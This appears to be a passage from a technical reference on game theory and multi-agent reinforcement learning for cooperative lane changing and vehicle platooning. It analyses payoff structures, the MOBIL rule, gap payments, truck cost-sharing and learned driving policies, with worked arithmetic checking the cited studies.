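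In the simplest game, two vehicles each choose to cooperate or defect, which makes four outcomes. A vehicle's payoff is CC if both cooperate, DD if both defect, CD if it cooperates and the other defects, and DC if it defects and the other cooperates.

*Social Learning for Sequential Driving Dilemmas* (2023) gives a standard definition of a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (CC > DD), better than being the only one to cooperate (CC > CD), and better on average than taking turns exploiting each other (2CC > CD + DC). A vehicle must also have a reason to defect, either because it gains by defecting against a cooperator (DC > CC) or because it loses by cooperating with a defector (DD > CD). If both are true, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If only DC > CC holds, it is a game of chicken, and if only DD > CD holds, it is a stag hunt.

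The payoffs in this table are illustrative and in cents:

| Situation | Both cooperate (CC) | Only this car cooperates (CD) | Only the other car cooperates (DC) | Neither cooperates (DD) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two distant cars adjust their speeds to meet and platoon | 6 | −4 | 0 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| A merging car and a highway car both make room | −1 | −3 | 0 | −50 | Chicken |
| Two platoon members stay instead of taking a faster lane | 5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |

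In the stag hunt, forming a platoon would save each of two cars 10 cents, and adjusting speed to meet costs each car 4 cents. If only one car adjusts, they never meet and it loses the 4 cents. A self-interested car will therefore cooperate only if it predicts that the other will too.

When a car merges, each driver would prefer the other to do all the adjusting. If neither adjusts, they brake hard or collide, so a driver who is sure the other won't yield does best to yield.

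In the third situation, each car gains more by leaving the platoon, whatever the other car does. If one leaves, it gains 8 cents from the faster lane and the other loses its partner. If both leave, they crowd the faster lane and gain only 2 cents each, compared with 5 cents each if both had stayed. People who deal with each other repeatedly can punish defectors, but two cars on a highway will probably never meet again.

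A change in prices can turn the same manoeuvre into a different game. If the two platoon members value time half as much, the gains from the faster lane fall from 8 and 2 cents to 4 and 1. A vehicle then no longer benefits from leaving a partner that stays, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

In *Social Learning for Sequential Driving Dilemmas*, simulated cars learned a cooperative and a selfish way of driving by trial and error, and pairs of cars then played each combination to determine the payoffs. An intersection without traffic lights was a prisoner's dilemma, but forming a platoon on a two-lane highway was not a dilemma, because cooperating gave the highest payoff whatever the other car did. (The paper also places the highway results in the fourth quadrant of a plot, which would make them a stag hunt, but this contradicts its inequalities and explanation.) The highway result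 follows largely from the set-up. The game rewarded platooning, and neither lane was faster because a moving car always advanced one cell per step. The game therefore left out the temptation in the third row of the table.

### The MOBIL lane-change rule

Lin, Li and Jabari (2019), in *Pay to change lanes*, point out that most lane-change models treat the manoeuvre as one vehicle's decision and tend to ignore the competition for space. MOBIL, which Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published in 2007, is a widely used rule that at least counts the effect on neighbours. The name stands for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". A car changes lanes if

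(*ã*<sub>c</sub> − *a*<sub>c</sub>) + *p* [(*ã*<sub>n</sub> − *a*<sub>n</sub>) + (*ã*<sub>o</sub> − *a*<sub>o</sub>)] > Δ*a*

Here *a* is a vehicle's acceleration if the car considering the change stays in its lane, and *ã* is its acceleration if that car changes lanes. The subscripts stand for the car considering the change (c), its new follower in the other lane (n) and its old follower (o). The politeness factor *p* sets how much weight the followers' accelerations get, and the threshold Δ*a* prevents changes for trivial gains. A separate safety condition forbids any change that would make the new follower brake harder than a set limit, such as 4 m/s².

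Suppose a car would gain 1.0 m/s² by changing lanes, its new follower would lose 1.5, its old follower would gain 0.3, and the threshold is 0.2. The followers together would lose 1.2.

- With *p* = 0, the left side is 1.0 and the car changes lanes.
- With *p* = 0.5, it is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the car still changes lanes.
- With *p* = 1, it is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the car stays.

The car changes lanes only if its politeness *p* is below 2/3. A car with a politeness of 0.5 therefore still changes lanes, even though its neighbours lose more than it gains.

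### How speed-seeking breaks up a platoon

MOBIL compares accelerations at one moment and doesn't include fuel savings or road space, so a car that follows the rule has no reason to stay in a platoon.

Suppose five cars platoon in the right lane at 27 m/s with 6 m gaps, and the left lane is empty. The third car's preferred speed is 33 m/s. In the platoon its acceleration is zero. In the left lane, a common car-following formula with a maximum acceleration of 1.5 m/s² gives it about 0.8 m/s². This gain exceeds the 0.2 m/s² threshold for changing lanes, so the car moves to the left lane.

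Under MOBIL, a polite third car would leave the platoon even more readily than a selfish one. When it leaves, the gap ahead of the fourth car grows from 6 to 17 m, and the fourth car can speed up for a moment, say at 0.3 m/s². MOBIL counts this as a benefit to the old follower, so with *p* = 1 the left side of the rule rises from 0.8 to 1.1.

The fourth car makes the same comparison. If it also prefers a higher speed, it follows the third car out. If it doesn't, it has to either close the gap or drop back to 60 m and lead a new platoon. Dropping back splits the platoon into two pairs, and a lane of pairs carries about 40 percent fewer vehicles than a lane of five-car platoons.

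The cars that left then catch up with a slower vehicle in the left lane. The right lane now offers higher acceleration, so they follow the rule and move back, possibly into a gap just ahead of one of the pairs, whose cars then have to brake. As more cars move to the faster lane, it slows down, and each car soon loses the gain that justified its lane change.

A designer could raise the threshold by adding a penalty for leaving a platoon, but no single value works for every car. A penalty of 0.5 m/s² is too small to keep the third car in the platoon. A penalty of 1.2 m/s² keeps it there, but also holds a car that prefers 33 m/s behind a truck driving at 80 km/h, because the gain from passing is about 1.2 m/s² and the total threshold is 1.4 m/s². Whether that car should pass depends on what its passengers' time is worth, which is why Heinovski and colleagues' algorithm for choosing a platoon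 compares trip costs in money.

### Failing to cooperate without a conflict of interest

Two cars can also fail to form a platoon when both want the same thing. The following calculation is this reference's own.

Two cars drive in adjacent lanes, one far enough ahead of the other that they can change lanes without touching. Both would gain equally from platooning, and neither cares which lane they use. At each step, each car moves to the other's lane with probability one half, without knowing what the other will do. There are four equally likely outcomes:

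- Only the car in front moves, and they form a platoon.
- Only the car behind moves, and they form a platoon.
- Both move, so they swap lanes and are still apart.
- Neither moves.

The two cars therefore end up in the same lane only half the time at each step. On average they need two steps and two lane changes, when one lane change would have been enough, and one pair in eight is still apart after three steps. If each car moves with probability *q*, they succeed with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is highest at one half, so no other probability does better. If both always move, they swap lanes at every step and never end up together.

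The cars need something that distinguishes them, such as a radio message or a convention that the car behind moves. With such a convention they succeed at the first step. Raising the reward for platooning or making the cars more altruistic changes nothing here, because they already agree on the goal.

### Social value orientation

Social value orientation is a measure from psychology that states how much weight a person gives to someone else's reward. It is an angle φ, and the person maximises

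cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

At 0° only the person's own reward counts, and at 90° only the other's does. At 45° both count equally, a weighting psychologists call prosocial. A competitive person has an angle around −45° and gains satisfaction from the other's loss.

Dividing the formula by cos(φ) gives the person's own reward plus tan(φ) times the other's. The tangent plays the same role as MOBIL's politeness factor, so a politeness of 0.5 corresponds to about 27° and a politeness of 1 to 45°.

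In the earlier example of car A stuck behind a truck, car B would lose less than 0.4 cents by making room, while A loses about 5 cents for every minute it stays stuck. If yielding spares A one minute, B yields whenever tan(φ) exceeds 0.4/5, or φ exceeds about 5°. Because A gains so much more than B loses, B needs very little altruism to yield, but at exactly 0° it keeps the gap closed.

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, estimated this angle for human drivers. They took 92 merges from camera recordings of traffic on US Highway 101 and learned from the data what drivers value, such as progress and comfort. For each candidate angle, they computed the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no driver can gain by changing only their own. They then chose the angle whose predicted path best matched the car's actual path.

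The baseline model treated other cars as obstacles that keep to their lane. Compared with that baseline, modelling the drivers as selfish players of a game cut the error in predicted positions by 5 percent, giving each driver the best constant angle cut it by 18 percent, and updating the angle during the merge cut it by 25 percent. Merging drivers were also more competitive than the drivers they merged in front of.

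The angle changed within seconds. In one merge, the driver in the target lane looked selfish while keeping the gap closed, prosocial while dropping back, and selfish again once the other car was in. The estimate therefore describes a driver's behaviour at a given moment better than it describes their personality. A driver who drops back only to avoid a collision would also look prosocial.

In an automated vehicle, the angle is a setting, which Schwarting and colleagues suggest could be prosocial by default and more competitive while merging. Experiments on how people programme their cars show that owners may prefer other settings.

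### Paying for a gap

If car A gains more from a lane change than car B loses, A can pay B to make room. Lin and colleagues propose that connected cars make these payments automatically for discretionary lane changes. Each car broadcasts its speed and what an hour is worth to its passengers, and a formula converts the few seconds gained or lost into money.

In their worked example, car A's time is worth $10 an hour. Changing lanes would let it drive briefly at 55 km/h instead of 25, saving 2.26 seconds, worth 0.62 cents. Car B's time is worth $25 an hour, but it would lose only 0.34 seconds, worth 0.23 cents. A changes lanes and pays B 0.31 cents. Both are better off, even though A's time is worth less.

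The price is half the total gain because, in the model, a breakdown of talks would hurt both vehicles equally. A threatens to change lanes anyway, and B threatens to keep the gap closed, so they would crash if both carried out their threats.

This is a weak point, because B can decline. Suppose B's loss were 0.40 cents. A's lane change would still produce a net gain, and the formula would still give B 0.31 cents, so B would do better to refuse. If B's loss were greater than A's gain, B would keep the gap closed and, under the formula, pay A for staying put. A car could then earn money by asking for gaps it doesn't want. If the bargaining instead started from the existing situation, in which B keeps its place, the price in the original example would lie between 0.23 and 0.62 cents, with a midpoint of about 0.43.

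Lin and colleagues simulated the scheme on a two-lane road with one car that placed a high value on time for every four that placed a low value on it. High-value cars mostly paid and saved time, and low-value cars mostly earned money and lost time. Both groups benefited overall, most of all in heavy traffic that still left room to change lanes. The benefit was close to zero on empty roads, in complete jams, and when fewer than 5 percent of cars took part. A rare car with a very high value of time could cut its travel time by at most about 38 percent, however much it offered, because it paid only the car behind the gap, while the car ahead in its own lane still blocked it.

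The scheme assumes that cars report their value of time honestly. In the simulation, cars that misreported it lost money in dense traffic, but Lin and colleagues only conjecture that honest reporting is always in a car's interest.

### Dividing what a platoon saves

In a platoon, the follower saves more fuel than the leader. Suppose two trucks each use €40 of fuel per 100 km, and the leader saves 5 percent and the follower 12 percent, values taken from Chen and Hall's ranges for trucks. The leader gains €2.00 and the follower €4.80, so two trucks that agree to platoon may still both refuse to lead. If the follower pays the leader €1.40, each gains €3.40 and neither would gain by switching positions.

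Johansson, Nekouei and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Hub-Based Platoon Coordination Under Uncertain Travel Times*, studied trucks from competing companies that share the savings from platooning. Each truck chooses how long to wait at hubs, such as freight terminals, so that it can leave with others. The model assumes that the leader saves nothing, that each follower saves the same amount, and that the platoon divides the total equally.

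They prove that this is a potential game, meaning that a single function of all the trucks' plans changes by exactly as much as a truck's payoff when that truck alone changes its plan. If trucks take turns improving their plans, the function rises each time. Because there are finitely many plans, the process must end, and it ends at a Nash equilibrium. No central planner has to order any truck to wait, although a trusted computer has to collect the plans and calculate the result.

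One simulation had trucks travelling between 34 hubs in Sweden, with travel times based on real delays. A follower saved 1.7 kronor per km, mostly through a lighter workload for its driver. Every five minutes of waiting cost 22 kronor, and no truck could wait more than 20 minutes in total. When 1,000 trucks revised their plans along the way, they drove about 40 percent of the distance as followers. This would cut total fuel use by 4 percent if each follower saved 10 percent.

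Equal sharing still leaves some worthwhile platoons unformed. At these prices, two trucks that platoon for 60 km save 102 kronor, or 51 each. A third truck would raise the total to 204 kronor, or 68 each. If it has to wait 20 minutes, at a cost of 88 kronor, it won't join for a share of 68. Yet its joining would add 102 kronor to the group's savings, more than the wait costs. The other two trucks would receive 34 kronor of that increase without waiting, and they would have to pay the third truck some of it to make the platoon form.

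An auction could decide which truck leads when some mind leading more than others. Each truck bids the payment it would need to lead. The lowest bidder leads, and the others together pay it the second-lowest bid. If three trucks would need €2.80, €3.50 and €4.20, the first leads for €3.50 and the other two pay €1.75 each. In an ordinary auction of this type, each bidder does best by bidding honestly. Here the truck that would need €3.50 helps to pay the price its own bid sets, so it would pay less by bidding €2.90.

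A company could also sell platooning as a service. Bhosale, Roychowdhury and Abraham (2026), in *Platooning as a Service (PlaaS)*, model a provider that drives the lead vehicle and sets a fee per km, and a customer who then decides how far to follow. In their example, the customer travels 500 km, at 60 km/h alone or 42 km/h in the platoon. With subsidies of ₹50 per km to both provider and customer, the customer follows for 411 km, pays ₹206 per km, and cuts its total cost from ₹104,544 to ₹96,094.

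These amounts are not realistic. After subtracting the costs of time and fatigue from the cost of driving alone, about ₹90,800 remains for fuel. At the model's price of ₹105 per litre, this is 173 litres per 100 km, several times what a heavy truck burns. Most of the fuel saving comes from driving slowly. In the model, fuel use rises with the square of speed, so slowing from 60 to 42 km/h cuts it to 49 percent, and the slipstream only lowers it further to 34 percent. A real customer could slow down without paying anyone, but the model fixes the customer's speed at 60 km/h when driving alone.

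The model's result on subsidies doesn't depend on these fuel figures. At this ratio of speeds, the provider raises its fee by about ₹38 per km when the government gives the customer ₹50 per km, so the customer keeps ₹12. If the provider receives the ₹50 instead, it lowers its fee by ₹12. A single provider that sets the price therefore keeps about three quarters of the subsidy, whether the government gives it to the provider or the customer.

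### Congestion and altruistic vehicles

Payments within a platoon do not account for other road users. *A Study of Truck Platooning Incentives Using a Congestion Game* (Farokhi and Johansson, 2013) models cars as well as trucks. In a congestion game, each player chooses a resource that becomes worse as more players choose it. Here, drivers choose when to use a road, weighing their preferred time against the average speed. Traffic data from a Stockholm highway showed speed falling by 0.011 km/h for each additional vehicle in a 15-minute interval, up to about 1,000 vehicles. Trucks also gain from driving at the same time as other trucks, because they can platoon.

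This is a potential game with cars alone, but generally not once trucks are added, because the two groups affect each other unequally. An extra truck only slows a car, while an extra car slows a truck and also reduces its platooning benefit, which Farokhi and Johansson assume to be smaller at low speeds. They prove that either a tax on cars or a subsidy to trucks restores the potential function and so guarantees an equilibrium.

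If the platooning benefit grows in proportion to the number of trucks, the tax on each car grows roughly with the square of that number. The tax is almost four times as high with 20 trucks on the road as with 10, which discourages cars from driving at the hours when trucks travel together. The proof shows that drivers' choices can settle into a stable pattern under such a tax, but it does not show that the resulting traffic is better. Farokhi and Johansson leave the design of socially optimal taxes to future work.

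Instead of changing prices, designers could make automated vehicles altruistic. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) studies this at a bottleneck where an entry ramp and an exit ramp lie close together. Through drivers in the lane beside the ramps can stay among the merging cars or move to another lane. Selfish drivers move over too often. The altruistic vehicles choose whatever minimises total delay, and the human drivers then respond selfishly.

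In their example, delay doesn't fall until about 60 percent of vehicles are altruistic, and it reaches its minimum at about 70 percent. Suppose 60 of every 100 drivers stay in the lane when everyone is selfish, and 70 staying would be best. When an altruistic car stays, the lane becomes slightly more crowded, so a selfish driver who would have stayed moves over instead. The number in the lane remains 60 until altruistic cars fill all 60 places. After that, each additional altruistic car that stays, up to 70, reduces the total delay.

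Between those two points, the altruistic vehicles' own delay rises considerably while everyone else's trip gets faster. If vehicles weigh their own delay against everyone's, overall delay falls by less, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the best outcome requires stronger coordination or regulation. These results apply to lane choice at a bottleneck. They also cite simulations in which 5 to 10 percent of automated vehicles raised average speeds by damping stop-and-go waves, which selfish drivers can't cancel by switching lanes in the same way.

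### Games that include collisions

Most of these games represent a collision only as a large negative payoff. Modelling how cars avoid collisions over many steps makes equilibria harder to find and sometimes impossible to write down explicitly.

In a Markov game, several agents act step by step in a changing environment, each collecting its own rewards. Such a game may have no equilibrium in which each agent follows a fixed plan without randomising, and learning methods may never settle. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Liu, 2026) gives conditions under which a Markov game is a potential game and avoids both problems. Each vehicle's movement must depend only on its own actions. Its reward may contain terms that concern only itself, such as keeping to a desired speed, and terms it shares with one other vehicle, such as a penalty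 for coming too close. The shared terms must be equal for both vehicles.

In 500 simulated tests of this approach, a car that had to merge from a ramp into a lane with eight other vehicles always merged without colliding, whether the others followed the same trained policy or a standard car-following rule.

The condition of equal shared terms fits a near-collision between two similar cars. It fails when a near-collision carries a larger penalty for a car than for the truck beside it. It also fails in a platoon where the follower saves more fuel than the leader, unless they share the savings equally, as the trucks in Johansson and colleagues' game do.

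*Control of Vehicle Platoons with Collision Avoidance Using Noncooperative Differential Games* (Jond, 2023) models a platoon as a differential game, in which players act continuously, here by adjusting their acceleration. Each follower wants to reach a set distance behind the vehicle ahead, at the same speed, by a fixed time, with as little control effort as possible. The terms each follower minimizes are all squares, so the conditions for an optimum are linear equations, and Jond derives an exact formula for the only equilibrium.

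Nothing in this version stops a follower from getting too close on the way. Jond therefore adds a penalty that rises steeply as the follower approaches a minimum distance, which makes the equations nonlinear. To calculate its best acceleration, a follower has to know its final position, which depends on that acceleration. Jond estimates the equilibrium by using the position the vehicle would reach if it did nothing. The method worked in a simulation of five vehicles, but Jond does not prove that the estimate gives each vehicle its best choice or always keeps the gaps safe.

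A designer can avoid this difficulty by keeping collisions out of the payoffs and letting the vehicles bargain or optimise only over manoeuvres that already pass a safety filter such as RSS. Lin and colleagues also hold that safety should not be traded.

### Good prices or binding rules

Relying on prices makes the most sense where a vehicle has time to decide and can refuse a bad offer. In Johansson and colleagues' study, trucks form platoons across a whole country even though each seeks only its own profit, as long as leaders receive their share. Unlike a fixed rule, prices can also let the vehicle with the most urgent trip go first.

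The case for binding rules is that a deal between two cars can harm others that are not part of it. When B drops back for A, it loses about 0.9 seconds, and so may every car close behind it. If there are 20 such cars, their lost time is worth about 7.5 cents at €15 an hour. Suppose A saves one minute, worth 25 cents, but gives up 20 cents' worth of benefit from platooning behind the truck, for a net gain of 5 cents. A and B would still agree on a price, even though the cars behind would lose more than the two of them gained. Lin and colleagues' simulated traffic did not slow down overall when cars traded gaps, which suggests that such losses are small or that other gains offset them, at least on their two-lane road.

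Human drivers are a greater difficulty because they can't take part in automatic payments, and at Wang and colleagues' bottleneck they use up the benefit of other vehicles' restraint. Making automated vehicles more generous doesn't solve this until they are the majority. A rule that also binds human drivers, such as a ban on changing lanes beside the ramps, could work at any penetration rate.

Even a market for gaps needs a rule about who owns the gap. A has to pay if B has the right to keep its place, but B has to pay to keep A out if A has the right to enter, for instance because its lane is ending. Without transaction costs, bargaining leads to the same lane change in both cases, but different drivers pay. The amounts in Lin and colleagues' example are fractions of a cent, so even a small fee per transaction would stop most trades, and the initial rule would then decide who yields.

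## Simulated vehicles that learn how to drive

Simulated cars can learn by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest payoff, whereas game theory derives the best behaviour from the same payoffs. Researchers can therefore use learning to study traffic too complicated to solve on paper, with dozens of vehicles interacting over many steps. Learning also exposes mistakes in the payoffs, because a simulated car may earn its reward through behaviour the designers did not intend.

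### How a simulated car learns

Most of this work models traffic as a Markov game. At each step, a learning car receives an observation, such as the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. A rule called a policy then picks an action based on that observation, typically speeding up, slowing down, changing lanes or doing nothing. The simulator moves all the vehicles and gives each learning car a reward, a number calculated from what just happened using the designer's formula. Simulated human drivers usually follow fixed formulas, often MOBIL for lane changes and a standard car-following model for speed.

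A good policy has to take later steps into account. Designers multiply a reward *k* steps ahead by γ*ᵏ*, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, which is 10 for γ = 0.9. Suppose a car receives a penalty of 1 for each step it follows a truck and a single penalty of 3 for changing lanes. With γ = 0.9, the penalties for following the truck add up to 10, so the car should change lanes. With γ = 0.5, they add up to only 2, so the car stays behind the truck for the whole trip.

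Many of the studies use Q-learning. *Q*(*o*, *a*) is a car's estimate of the total discounted reward it will collect if it takes action *a* after observation *o* and then acts as well as it can. After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate towards the reward the car received plus γ times the highest *Q* in the new situation. A neural network stores the estimates because there are too many situations to list. During training, the car sometimes acts at random, which lets it find actions whose value it had underestimated. After training, it always takes the action with the highest *Q*.

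The designer also decides whether each car learns from its own reward or from a shared one. Suppose that opening a gap lowers car B's reward by 1 and raises car A's by 12. If each car receives its own reward, B learns to keep the gap closed. If both receive the average of their rewards, opening the gap is worth 5.5 to each, so B learns to open it. The shared reward removes the conflict of interest rather than resolving it, because both cars are now trained to maximize the same quantity.

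Team rewards make learning harder because a car can hardly tell what its own action contributed. If 12 cars share the average reward, B's good deed raises it by about 0.9, but the actions of the other ten cars also push it up and down. As a compromise, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Lane Changing of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, gave each car the average reward of itself and its close neighbours. On a simulated two-lane road 520 m long, with up to six automated and six human-driven cars, cars trained this way earned more than cars trained on the average over all automated cars. The difference grew as they added vehicles, but its size is uncertain because they trained each version with only two random seeds.

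Training is also difficult because all the cars learn at once. A gap that was safe to enter earlier in training, because the car behind always braked, may not be safe after that car's policy changes. Some researchers therefore let one car learn while the others' policies stay frozen, then copy the result to all of them. Others train all the cars together, using information that no single car would have on the road.

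### Two cars that earn a reward for platooning

*Social Learning for Sequential Driving Dilemmas* simulated cars at an intersection and on a two-lane highway. Only the intersection was a prisoner's dilemma. The rewards for the cooperative and selfish policies differed only in a weight *w*, which was larger for the cooperative policy. Each reward was (1 − *w*) times a private part, mainly travel time, plus *w* times a part for the desired social outcome, such as avoiding a crash. In each round, the program paired cars at random from a pool so that no car could adapt to one particular partner. Each payoff at the intersection is an average over 1,000 games.

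Because the intersection was a prisoner's dilemma, a car did better by driving on even when the other car did too. That can hold only if crashes are rare or their penalty is small compared with that of waiting. In a later version of the game by an overlapping group of researchers, a car loses 5 points for a crash and 2 for every step, so a crash is no worse than waiting two and a half steps. If the designer sets a high enough penalty for crashing, yielding to a car that drives on becomes the better choice, and the same intersection is a game of chicken.

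The later version also gives figures for the platooning reward, and they largely explain why the highway was not a dilemma. A car appears to lose 4 points every step, whether it drives on, stops or changes lanes, and platooning earns it 2. The following arithmetic is this reference's own. A platooning car loses 2 points per step and a lone car loses 4. Moving over to join a partner takes one step, and the car recovers the 4 points lost on that step after two steps of platooning. The partner doesn't have to do anything. A purely selfish car would therefore join, and it would leave only for a lane more than twice as fast, which the game did not have.

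If the 2 points went instead to the traffic behind, which gets much of the benefit of saved road space, the car would lose 4 points by moving over and gain nothing, so no selfish car would form a platoon. Rewarding each car for platooning is a legitimate way to remove a dilemma, much like the payments between trucks. But an experiment that starts with such a reward can't show whether cars on a real highway, where they get no reward, face a dilemma.

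### Language models as drivers

In the later version, *Can LLMs Understand Social Norms in Autonomous Driving Games?*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) replaced the trained policies with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. At each step, a program sent GPT-4 a separate prompt for each car, which described the road, the rewards and the positions of all cars and asked for that car's next move. GPT-4 had no memory of earlier steps and did not know what the other car was choosing. The highway was a grid of two lanes with nine cells each. A run succeeded if the two cars shared a lane at least once and finished without crashing.

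The researchers added background cars that followed a fixed plan and made 50 runs with each number of them:

| Background cars | Successful runs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 49 |
| 3 | 43 |
| 4 | 40 |

The cars usually needed one lane change and never more than three, and most changes came before the fourth step. The drop from 48 to 40 is larger than chance would normally produce, so the background cars probably got in the way.

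The measure of success is weak, however. As the earlier example of two cars in adjacent lanes showed, cars that each change lanes on a coin flip share a lane half the time. If none crashed, 99.6 percent of such pairs would share a lane at least once over eight steps. In most runs with a platoon, the GPT-4 cars platooned more than 60 percent of the time, which is only somewhat better than the coin flippers' 50 percent.

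The rewards also have a serious flaw: a car can score better by crashing early than by finishing the trip. This is again this reference's own calculation, and it assumes that a crash ends the game and that the 4 points apply to every action. A car that needs eight steps to reach the end scores −32 if it drives alone and −16 if it platoons all the way. A car that crashes in its first step scores −4 − 5 = −9, and one that platoons for three steps and crashes in the fourth scores −15, which is still better than −16. The crash penalty would have to be above 28, instead of 5, to make a first-step crash worse than a lone trip.

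GPT-4 rarely crashed anyway, because it had only read a description of the rewards and had not trained on them. A car that learned from the same rewards by trial and error would have an incentive to crash as early as possible. A designer who adds a penalty for each step to make cars hurry can easily forget that a crash also stops the penalties.

At the intersection, one of two GPT-4 cars yielded in 48 of 50 runs without background cars and in all 50 with one to four. One car stopped well before the crossing an average of 1.42 times per run, and the other never did. When the researchers raised the reward for driving on from −2 to 0, early stops fell to 0.48 per run and successful runs fell from 48 to 47. They interpreted this as a trade-off between waiting time and safety. Waiting clearly fell, but one more failure in 50 runs is well within chance. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so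 its scores are weak evidence of how a current model would drive.

### Learning to change lanes for a platoon

Mu, Zhang and Park (2026), in *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic*, trained cars on a problem much closer to highway platooning. Each run simulates 80 seconds of traffic on a three-lane road with 24 vehicles, a chosen share of which are CAVs. Each CAV decides once a second whether to change lanes, while ACC or CACC controls its speed. At 20 m/s, it keeps a gap of 24 m behind another CAV and 34 m behind a human driver. These platoons are much looser than the ones with gaps of 6 m.

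All CAVs receive the same team reward, a weighted sum of six terms:

| Term | What the simulator measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Average of each CAV's speed divided by 20 m/s, at most 1 per car | 0.2 |
| Platooning | Share of CAVs in a platoon | 0.3 |
| Lasting platoons | Share of CAVs that have been in a platoon for at least 3 seconds | 1.0 |
| Collisions | Minus the number of collisions | 5.0 |
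| Close approach | Average penalty of 0.5 per CAV if its time-to-collision is 1 to 2 seconds, and 1 if it is shorter | 1.0 |
| Lane changes | Average penalty of 1 per lane change, 1.5 if the CAV leaves a platoon, and more for quick repeats | 0.5 |

Time-to-collision is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speeds.

These weights make platooning worth far more than speed. Leaving aside the average over cars, a CAV in a lasting platoon adds 1.3 per second, while driving at full speed adds only 0.2. A CAV that platoons behind a truck at 15 m/s instead of 20 loses 0.05 per second. If it moved out to pass alone, it would regain the 0.05 but lose the 1.3 and incur a 0.75 penalty for the lane change. A policy that maximises this reward would therefore stay behind the truck for hours. This could not show up in the simulation, because the human drivers' desired speeds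 were all between 18 and 22 m/s and every CAV's was exactly 20, so speed and platooning conflicted only mildly.

The collision weight is smaller than it looks. If all CAVs drive at full speed in lasting platoons, the team earns a reward of 1.5 per second, so a collision that counts once cancels a little over three seconds of perfect driving. Zhou and colleagues, by comparison, gave collisions a weight of 200 and full speed a weight of 1 per step. In Mu and colleagues' system, fixed safety rules provide much of the collision avoidance that might appear to come from the reward.

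The learning method, QMIX, trains the cars centrally but lets each decide for itself on the road. Each CAV estimates the value of its possible actions, *Q*, from what it observes. During training, a second network mixes these values into one value for the whole team, with weights that depend on the state of the road and are never negative. Raising one car's value therefore can't lower the team's value, so the cars find the team's best combination of actions when each picks its own best action.

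Non-negative mixing weights make some situations hard to represent. When two cars in adjacent lanes want to platoon, changing lanes helps if the other car stays and is useless if it moves too. The weights can't express this reversal, so the cars have to learn separate roles from what they observe, for example that the car behind moves.

Each CAV observes a grid that covers its own lane and the two beside it, from 40 m behind to 80 m ahead, plus a radio summary of connected vehicles up to 300 m ahead. The grid stays the same size regardless of the number of vehicles in it, so one policy works at every penetration rate. Mu and colleagues trained the policy at rates of 17, 25 and 33 percent and tested it at 12.5, 37.5 and 50 percent, with 100 runs each.

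They compared it with MOBIL and with a "greedy" rule, under which a CAV changes lanes only if MOBIL recommends a change towards the nearest connected vehicle. The platoon rate is the share of CAVs travelling in a platoon. The column for random order is this reference's own calculation of the chance that a CAV has another CAV directly ahead or behind if the 24 vehicles are in random order, eight to a lane.

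| Penetration rate | Random order | MOBIL | Greedy rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (3 CAVs) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 37.5% (9 CAVs) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 50% (12 CAVs) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

MOBIL thus produces platoons about as often as chance would. When CAVs make up 50 percent of traffic, the learned policy reduces the number outside a platoon from about four in twelve to just over one in twelve. At 12.5 percent, Mu and colleagues report a gain of 25 percent over the greedy rule, from 0.28 to 0.35. With three CAVs on the road, that is about one more platooning car in every five runs.

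Average speeds at 50 percent were nearly equal, at 19.5 m/s for MOBIL, 19.3 for the greedy rule and 19.4 for the learned policy. Estimated lane capacity, in the same order, was 1,809, 1,884 and 1,909 vehicles an hour, and CAVs changed lanes an average of 1.0, 0.4 and 1.5 times each. The greedy rule achieved about half of the learned policy's improvement over MOBIL in platooning, and three quarters of its improvement in capacity, with far fewer lane changes.

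Two other learned policies, one with a simpler way of mixing values and one without the grid, ended within a percentage point or two of QMIX with the grid but took longer to train. They reached a platoon rate of 0.65 after about 400 and 900 training runs, while QMIX with the grid passed 0.70 within about 100. What the cars learn here seems to depend more on the reward than on the algorithm.

Mu and colleagues illustrate the learned policy's advantage over the greedy rule with three CAVs in three different lanes. Under the greedy rule, the middle one moves over to join a faster neighbour, leaving the third alone. Under the learned policy, the outer two move to the middle lane and all three platoon. One of them also leaves a space that a human driver uses to get past slower traffic. The greedy rule can't produce this outcome because it takes into account only the nearest connected vehicle.

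### What happens when the weights change

Mu and colleagues retrained the policy with different weights at a penetration rate of 50 percent. The platoon rate hardly changed, but the number of lane changes did:

| Reward | Platoon rate | Lane changes per CAV |
|---|---|---|
| Default weights | 0.88 | 1.95 |
| Platooning weight doubled | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lane-change penalty halved | 0.84 | 2.98 |
| Lane-change penalty doubled | 0.85 | 2.21 |
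| No reward for speed | 0.85 | 2.61 |
| No reward for platooning or lasting platoons | 0.73 | about 5 |

Without the two platooning rewards, the platoon rate falls nearly to the level of random order, and the cars wander between lanes even though they still receive a penalty for each change. Removing the speed reward leaves the average speed unchanged at 19.42 m/s, which confirms that speed and cooperation conflict little on the simulated road.

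Lane changes rose from 1.95 with the default lane-change penalty to 2.21 with the doubled one, which contradicts Mu and colleagues' conclusion that a higher penalty steadily suppresses them. Two training runs rarely end with the same policy, so differences of this size may be due to chance, and only the large effects in the table are reliable.

A lane-change penalty has no single correct value. In *Cooperative Lane Changing via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2019) rewarded each car for driving near its desired speed and for the road's total flow, and subtracted a penalty α for each lane change. They simulated an accident that blocked a three-lane road. With α = 0, cars changed lanes freely and stop-and-go waves travelled back through the traffic. With α = 8, the waves faded, and after the accident traffic recovered to more than 15 m/s while the traffic with α = 0 was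 still congested.

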